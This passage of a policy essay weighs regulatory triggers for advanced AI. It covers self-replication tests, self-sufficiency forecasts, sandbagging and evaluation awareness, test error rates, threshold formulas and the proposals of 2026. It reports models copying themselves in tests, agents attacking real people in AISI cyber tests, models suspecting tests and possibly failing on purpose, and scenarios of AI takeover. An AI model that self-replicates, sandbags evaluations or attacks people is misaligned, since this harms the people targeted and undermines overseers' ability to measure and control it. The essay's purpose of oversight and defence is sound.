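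End-to-end tests have produced more alarming results. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves onto a machine they had access to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reported minimal risk, based on tests of separate steps. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

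Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes a Palisade Research study as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, although Fudan's announcement came more than a year earlier. Palisade's systems had to break into the target computers first. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for Opus 4, a model from May 2025. Claude had no access to its own weights, so it launched copies of Qwen, which would not count as self-replication under Fudan's definition. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected less frightening results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

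Anthropic added its own warning in October 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to finish. But *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks cheap, freely available models may be only months away from spreading across gadgets such as smart TVs. Compute thresholds designed for frontier models would probably miss models that small, and nobody can recall weights after a developer publishes them.

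These tests measure ability rather than inclination. In its trends report, AISI said it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. In 2026, however, it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was not self-replication, but it makes the earlier finding less reassuring.

Persisting seems to be harder than making a copy. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including models' trouble retaining context. A trigger that required only one copy in an easy environment would have fired in 2024, on systems that probably could not have lasted long outside a laboratory. A more useful trigger would require copies to survive, for example by running for a month on a test network while defenders try to remove them.

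### Cotra's empty world

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, after an argument over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She counts an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, factories, power plants and robots that already existed.

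Cotra thinks this milestone leaves less room for dispute than AGI. People interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently, but they can fairly easily picture what would have to keep working in a world without humans. An AI that excelled at desk work would clearly fail if nothing could repair the power grid. Cotra also suspects that many people who say AGI has arrived would find her forecast for self-sufficiency crazy, a disagreement that the word "AGI" can hide.

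At first, the AIs would only have to keep themselves running. Robots would maintain the power supply and data centres, and replace parts as they wore out. More efficient software would let the existing chips run some extra copies, but further growth would require robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find new materials and energy sources, cope with pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from events such as geomagnetic storms.

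Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still built and repaired all the power plants, even a very capable AI might not get enough robots working before the grid failed. Cotra's definition therefore includes what Narayanan and Kapoor call power, which most definitions of AGI leave out. She doubts that deployment would lag ability by more than a couple of years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and already trying to automate itself.

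Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten.

### Lee's doubts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

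Lee's doubts start with robots' bodies. Human hands combine many touch sensors with precise movement, and a human body can work for decades. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge, and need repairs after a few days. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote that pavement delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks that even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, producing 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones would take 10 to 20 years.

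Cotra replies that robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. Astra's success rate on a two-armed robot recently doubled between model versions, which supports her first claim but isn't evidence about wear and repair costs.

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee imagines a sudden handover, whereas Cotra expects AI to be running the machines before people vanish,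 so the objection depends on whether companies will automate that work.

Lee is unsure they will. He thinks chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already, and questions whether replacing the remaining staff would make the factories run much faster. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more factories, because she expects demand for AI chips to exceed what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can produce.

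Lee's best argument is that it is often cheapest to have a specialised machine do 95 to 99 percent of a job and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or repairing it. A company could work this way indefinitely, but self-sufficiency requires automating the last 1 percent too, at every mine, factory and power line, even where nobody would profit from it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks at once, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation at around the same time. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on whether such robots become cheap and durable.

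Humanoid robots may not be necessary. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could instead direct laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

### Past bare self-sufficiency

Planned Obsolescence also applies Cotra's scale of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, which includes everything needed to make and run AI, from chip-factory equipment to power plants. No major industry has reached even adequacy, where machines could produce some output without people. Farms have far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but they would still produce no harvest without people.

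Adequacy may fall short of self-sufficiency, which also requires replacing hardware as fast as it wears out. If AIs ran on 10 million chips and a tenth of them failed each year, automated factories would have to make a million chips a year just to keep the number steady.

Supremacy, the stage at which people would only hold production back, is far beyond bare self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI systems at that stage would beat people at practically any measurable physical task, from mining to launching objects into space. She expects that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

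### Clear, relevant and too late

An AI that meant to kill everyone and survive would first need to be self-sufficient, because it would soon shut down without people to maintain it. Self-sufficiency therefore tracks that risk very closely, but it is irrelevant to the risk of a criminal using AI to build a weapon. Cotra also points out that AI systems might take control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them.

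Self-sufficiency would also be a very late trigger. Cotra calls it "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker ones to be more directly relevant to policy. As long as AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, people can withhold them. A duty that began at self-sufficiency would take effect just as people lost that leverage.

Self-sufficiency is also hard to verify, despite its clear definition, because nobody can remove humanity for a few years to test it. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

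The relevant information would come from mines, chipmakers and grid operators in many countries, so an AI developer would find it hard to control the verdict, and any one regulator would find it hard to reach one. Companies could evade the rule by keeping an idle worker in every plant, so inspectors would have to check which operations stop when that worker is absent. Regulators would also need to revise the measures as factories and chips changed.

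### Earlier signs

Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, recording what people and robots do at each step and how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Regulators could use four measures to track progress towards self-sufficiency long before the number of people needed approached zero.

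| Indicator | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Robots building robots | Share of the work of making and repairing robots that robots do | Bought-in parts can hide human labour |
| Unattended plants | How long a chip factory or power station keeps up normal output with no staff, on site or remote | A short trial may end before anything breaks |
| Human hours per unit of output | Hours worked per chip or megawatt-hour, including suppliers' hours | Hours can fall a long way while a few people remain essential |
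| Essential people | The smallest workforce that could keep existing AI running | Nobody can count it directly |

Robot production has a natural tipping point, where a robot does as much work in its lifetime as it takes to build and repair one. Suppose that building a robot, including its parts and repairs, takes 500 hours of robot labour. If each robot works for 2,000 hours before it wears out, the fleet spends a quarter of its time replacing itself and can spend the rest on other work. If each robot lasts only 400 hours, the fleet shrinks, however many robots it starts with. Durability therefore matters as much as Lee suggests, and the number of robots sold would be a poor indicator by itself.

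The closest thing to a direct test of self-sufficiency is for a regulator to send the staff of one plant home, keep an emergency crew outside, and measure how long output lasts. A solar farm might run for weeks because nothing broke, so the trial would have to last long enough to include major repairs.

Data on human hours per unit are easier to collect, but they measure efficiency better than dependence on people. If hours per chip fell by 90 percent while output rose tenfold, the industry would still need as much human labour as before. Even after a fall of 99 percent, AI would still depend completely on people if machines could not do the remaining work.

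The number of people AI systems still need is more relevant to human control. Cotra worries that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, AI systems could rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. But he accepts that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Regulators should therefore count essential specialists separately from people who could simply follow instructions, since AI may stop needing the specialists much sooner.

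None of these indicators would warn of tiny self-replicating machines, because they might not need mines, chip factories or humanoid robots. Regulators would have to watch for such machines in the lab, for example by requiring notice of any AI-directed project to build machines that could reproduce outside the lab.

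## Turning a measurement into a trigger

A test produces a number, such as a time horizon of 40 hours, which a rule must turn into a yes or no. Someone must first judge how far to trust the number and how far below the dangerous level to set the threshold.

### Scores as lower bounds

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. They can write better prompts, attach tools, allow more attempts, or train a copy of the model on similar tasks. Customers and criminals may later find a method the testers missed, so a score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do. Bello notes that OpenAI describes its own evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound. But a score can be too high if the model memorised the answers or fooled the scorer.

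The number of attempts can matter a great deal. A model that breaks into a test computer in 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting in at least once in 20 independent attempts.

A rule can require a minimum elicitation effort, including the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It can also allow for what testers miss. If outside developers usually raise a model's score by half in the months after release, a regulator could multiply each new score by 1.5 before comparing it with the threshold. Developers who want to stay below the threshold have little reason to elicit well, so outside testers need enough access to do it themselves.

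### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Alignment evaluations examine what a model chooses to do, such as whether it would sabotage its developer's work, so the finding bears only indirectly on capability tests, which examine what a model can do. The model may also have considered the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

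A high score on a capability test is still evidence of capability, because suspecting a test can't help a model solve a problem that is beyond it. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, because a model that suspects a test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's figure suggests that a model inclined to sandbag would often have the chance, though it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did so.

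Bad behaviour in an alignment test counts as evidence even if the model thought its victims were imaginary, whereas good behaviour is open to doubt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident in AISI's cyber tests in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. When they recreated the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

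How often a model suspects a test matters less than how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The complaint is fair because a model that only mentions its suspicion is much less worrying than one that hides an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities.

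Testers can make sandbagging harder by training a copy of the model to do well on similar tasks, or by looking for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy problems in a single sensitive subject but solves hard ones elsewhere. Neither check is conclusive. Under a cautious rule, a high score would impose a duty, but a low score would remove one only if testers could show they had tried hard to get a better result.

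### Counting the mistakes

Even a test run in good faith makes mistakes. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models, 2 of which are above the threshold. The test misses 20 percent of the models above the threshold and wrongly flags 10 percent of those below it. On average, it will catch 1.6 of the models above the threshold, miss 0.4, and wrongly flag 1.8 below it. More than half of the flagged models are therefore below the threshold, even though the test classifies most models correctly.

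A regulator can change this balance by combining tests. The table assumes three tests with the same error rates and independent errors.

| Rule for flagging a model | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Any one of three tests | 1.98 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 29% |
| Any two of three tests | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 78% |
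| All three tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 98% |

Requiring two of three tests misses fewer dangerous models and raises fewer false alarms than using a single test. Flagging a model on any one of the three suits a light duty such as reporting, since it misses almost nothing and a false alarm does little harm. Requiring all three misses half of the dangerous models, which would be hard to accept for any purpose except perhaps criminal punishment.

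The benefit of using three tests shrinks if they tend to fail together, and disappears if they always do. A model that recognises one test may well recognise the other two, and three tests run with the same poor harness will all underestimate the model's capability.

Testing every model also raises the share of false alarms, because most of the added models are harmless. If the 2 dangerous models were among 200 instead of 20, a single test would wrongly flag about 20 harmless models, and only 7 percent of its alarms would be right. This is a good reason to use training compute as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, even though compute is a weak measure of danger.

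### How far below the danger to draw the line

A regulator who tests at intervals also has to allow for growth between tests. If an ability doubles every four months and tests come every six, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before anyone measures it again. The line must therefore sit at about a third of the dangerous level. If safeguards take time to build, that time counts too:

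line = dangerous level / 2^((interval + preparation time) / doubling time)

For example, suppose that the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take an expert a working month, or 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Tests every | Preparation time | Possible growth | Where the line must sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | None | 1.2 times | 140 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | None | 2.8 times | 59 hours |
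| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4.8 times | 35 hours |
| 2 months | 6 months | None | 8 times | 21 hours |

An elicitation allowance of 1.5 would lower each line by another third. With tests every six months and no preparation time, the line would fall from 59 hours to about 39.

Frequent testing lets a regulator set the threshold closer to the dangerous level, so that it catches fewer harmless models. But calculating the threshold requires a forecast of the doubling time. A threshold that was right for a four-month doubling time would be almost three times too high if the doubling time fell to two months. Progress is most likely to speed up like this when the warning matters most. Regulators can reduce this risk by also requiring a test whenever training compute grows by a set amount. Neither kind of testing would help much if a new training technique produced a sudden jump in capability.

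### Who sets, measures and revises it

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked experts to rate each of its 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They strongly preferred that the people who set thresholds be different from those who check models against them.

| Job | Who should do it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
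| | AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| | Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Checking models | AI companies | 0.79 |
| | State bodies | 0.89 |
| | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |

Survey respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them. They also agreed that AI systems should be checked before release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with every new version (1.30), but were less sure about checks during training (0.83). Testing finished models every six months would therefore fit their views better than inspecting unfinished ones, although a model can do harm during training.

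Respondents disagreed most about whether any thresholds should use training compute, and almost as much about whether crossing a capability threshold should determine if development pauses. On average, they were exactly neutral on making a risk threshold a strict rule against deployment, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of having companies notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

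The survey dates from autumn 2024, and only 116 of the 379 people invited completed it. It included no question on whether thresholds were a good tool, and some respondents volunteered doubts. But respondents preferred independent checking so strongly that the survey is still useful evidence about the division of labour.

Setting a threshold and measuring a model against it require different kinds of authority. Koessler and colleagues point out that whoever decides on an acceptable level of risk has to weigh harms against benefits, account for the cost of safeguards, and choose how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. They suggest consulting the public on these political choices, as the US nuclear regulator has done. Measurement is technical, and an accredited laboratory with full access to the model can do it without making any of those choices.

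Respondents wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which in the survey meant frequently updated. But governments can weaken a threshold as easily as companies can. Bello notes that in 2025 the US government revoked an order requiring developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and that in 2023 China's final rules exempted unreleased systems that the draft had covered. A fixed review date, published reasons and a rule that changes apply only to later models would make a self-serving revision easier to spot, though a government could still repeal the whole law.

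### The proposals of 2026

Four proposals from the autumn of 2026 would create triggers that apply to more than one company.

| Proposal | Condition | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | A developer trains a much stronger model | A wait of 60 to 90 days before the model helps build the next one | Government, with evidence from outside testers and evaluators inside companies |
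| Altman and Brockman's limits | A model reaches an agreed level relative to people | The developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before going further | Not specified |
| Pachocki's shared measure | Loss falls to an agreed figure | Shared safety standards apply | Anyone with the model and the test data could calculate the loss |
| The Finland–Norway call | A model crosses a capability threshold | An international institution convenes states | The institution, once states agree on thresholds |

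*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the most developed plan. It lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The wait is an attractive consequence because it needs no preparation and ends by itself. It applies to models much stronger than their predecessors, which avoids an absolute scale of ability, but someone still has to decide which models qualify.

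Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on AI capability itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a separate statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said that these limits "can increase over time" as safety measures improve and human capabilities grow. Constantin argues that the first threshold should depend on whether people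 can still monitor what models do. That threshold may be close, because AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Jakub Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026) before proposing loss as the shared measure. Altman and Brockman endorse a version of it called perplexity. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next piece of text. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.14, and a loss of 0.70 to about 2.01.

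Companies could compare perplexity only if they all measured it on the same hidden text. Perplexity is also a poor match for the first threshold that Altman and Brockman suggest, because two models that predict text equally well may differ in how easily people can monitor them. An agreement would therefore need to test this separately, using perplexity as a rough sign of when to run the test.

Bello reports that the European Commission and signatories in 29 countries back the Finland–Norway Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The Call proposes an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A meeting is a mild consequence, so states could hold one on fairly weak evidence. Bello objects that states can't act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that a model has crossed it. The most capable models are often unreleased, so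 the institution would also need some right to learn about them.

### Capture, or too little?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by shutting out rivals. Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had faced this accusation before for supporting regulation.

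Sacks's charge fits the risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators better than it fits the waiting period. A rich company can afford the first three more easily than a new one can, though an exemption for smaller developers, like the revenue threshold in California's law, would reduce that advantage. The waiting period mainly delays whoever is in the lead and gives followers time to catch up, so it is unlikely to help a leading company shut them out.

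Critics on the other side think the companies are offering too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that 14 days is hopelessly short. In one case Häggström considers, self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, so 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total, while the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's promise. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter issue, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

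Downes (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that can be raised later can still be a real limit, as speed limits are. But Constantin points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until someone settles these questions, Downes is right that the proposal sets no limits in practice.

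A company can capture a regulator by writing rules that are too hard for its rivals to meet or too easy for itself. That risk is a reason to let someone else choose the thresholds, but not a good reason to have no trigger.

Competition is a harder problem. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A national trigger can keep a company that pauses from falling behind domestic rivals, but not foreign ones. That favours short waits and reporting duties over indefinite halts, because they put a country at little disadvantage if a foreign rival ignores them.

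### A sample trigger

The draft below is meant to warn of AI that could take over AI research. It uses the two-of-three rule for its more expensive duty and assumes the danger begins at month-long tasks.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including models it has not released |
| Condition | (a) One of its models has a 50 percent time horizon of at least 40 hours. (b) Its models are improving at least twice as fast as in a fixed period before AI contributed much. (c) In at least four of eight month-long research projects, a team of its AI agents does as well without help as a team of its staff |
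| Evidence | An accredited laboratory tests every new model before the company uses it, and all models every six months. It uses hidden tasks, the best available harness and a version of the model that does not refuse. Expert judges score the research projects without knowing which team did the work |
| Decider | A public agency rules within 14 days of receiving the results. The company may appeal, but its duties apply in the meantime |
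| Consequence of meeting one measure | Monthly confidential reports to the agency, and a resident evaluator |
| Consequence of meeting two | For 60 days after it trains a more capable model, the company may not use that model for research on making AI more capable. The agency may extend this to 90 days |
| Review | Every December, after advice from a panel of experts, companies and the public. The old figures stay in force until the agency replaces them, and new ones apply only to models trained afterwards |

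As calculated above, the 40-hour line comes from dividing 167 hours by 2.8 for growth between tests and by 1.5 for missed elicitation, which gives about 39. Neither consequence needs preparation time. The best models of November 2026 are roughly at that line, and Anthropic has declared that its progress has doubled, so the 60-day wait might apply to Anthropic almost immediately. The agency would have to defend the wait as a precaution, since METR thinks it unlikely that Anthropic's latest model could fully automate research.

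This trigger could fail in several ways. Measures (a) and (b) both depend heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so their errors are not independent. A company whose models excelled at these tasks but had poor research judgment could meet both measures and have to wait unnecessarily. Its progress might also have doubled because it bought more chips. Making measure (c) a condition of the wait would correct for this, but the trial takes a month, is expensive, and is easy for a model to recognise and fail on purpose.

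The wording also leaves gaps. A company that trains one model continuously could avoid both the test and the wait by arguing that it has not yet trained a new one. If small updates doubled a model's 20-hour horizon every two months, the horizon would reach 160 hours by the next six-monthly test. The company could also describe an experiment as safety research, often with partial justification, when the results would make its next model more capable.

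The agency may fail too. If it had too few staff to rule within 14 days, the law would have to treat its silence as either permission or prohibition. Permission would make the trigger useless when many models arrived at once, while prohibition would block models only because the agency was behind. If the agency never updated the 40-hour line, within a year or two the first measure would probably cover every model these companies trained. The agency would then receive monthly reports on all of them and be no better able to tell which to read first.
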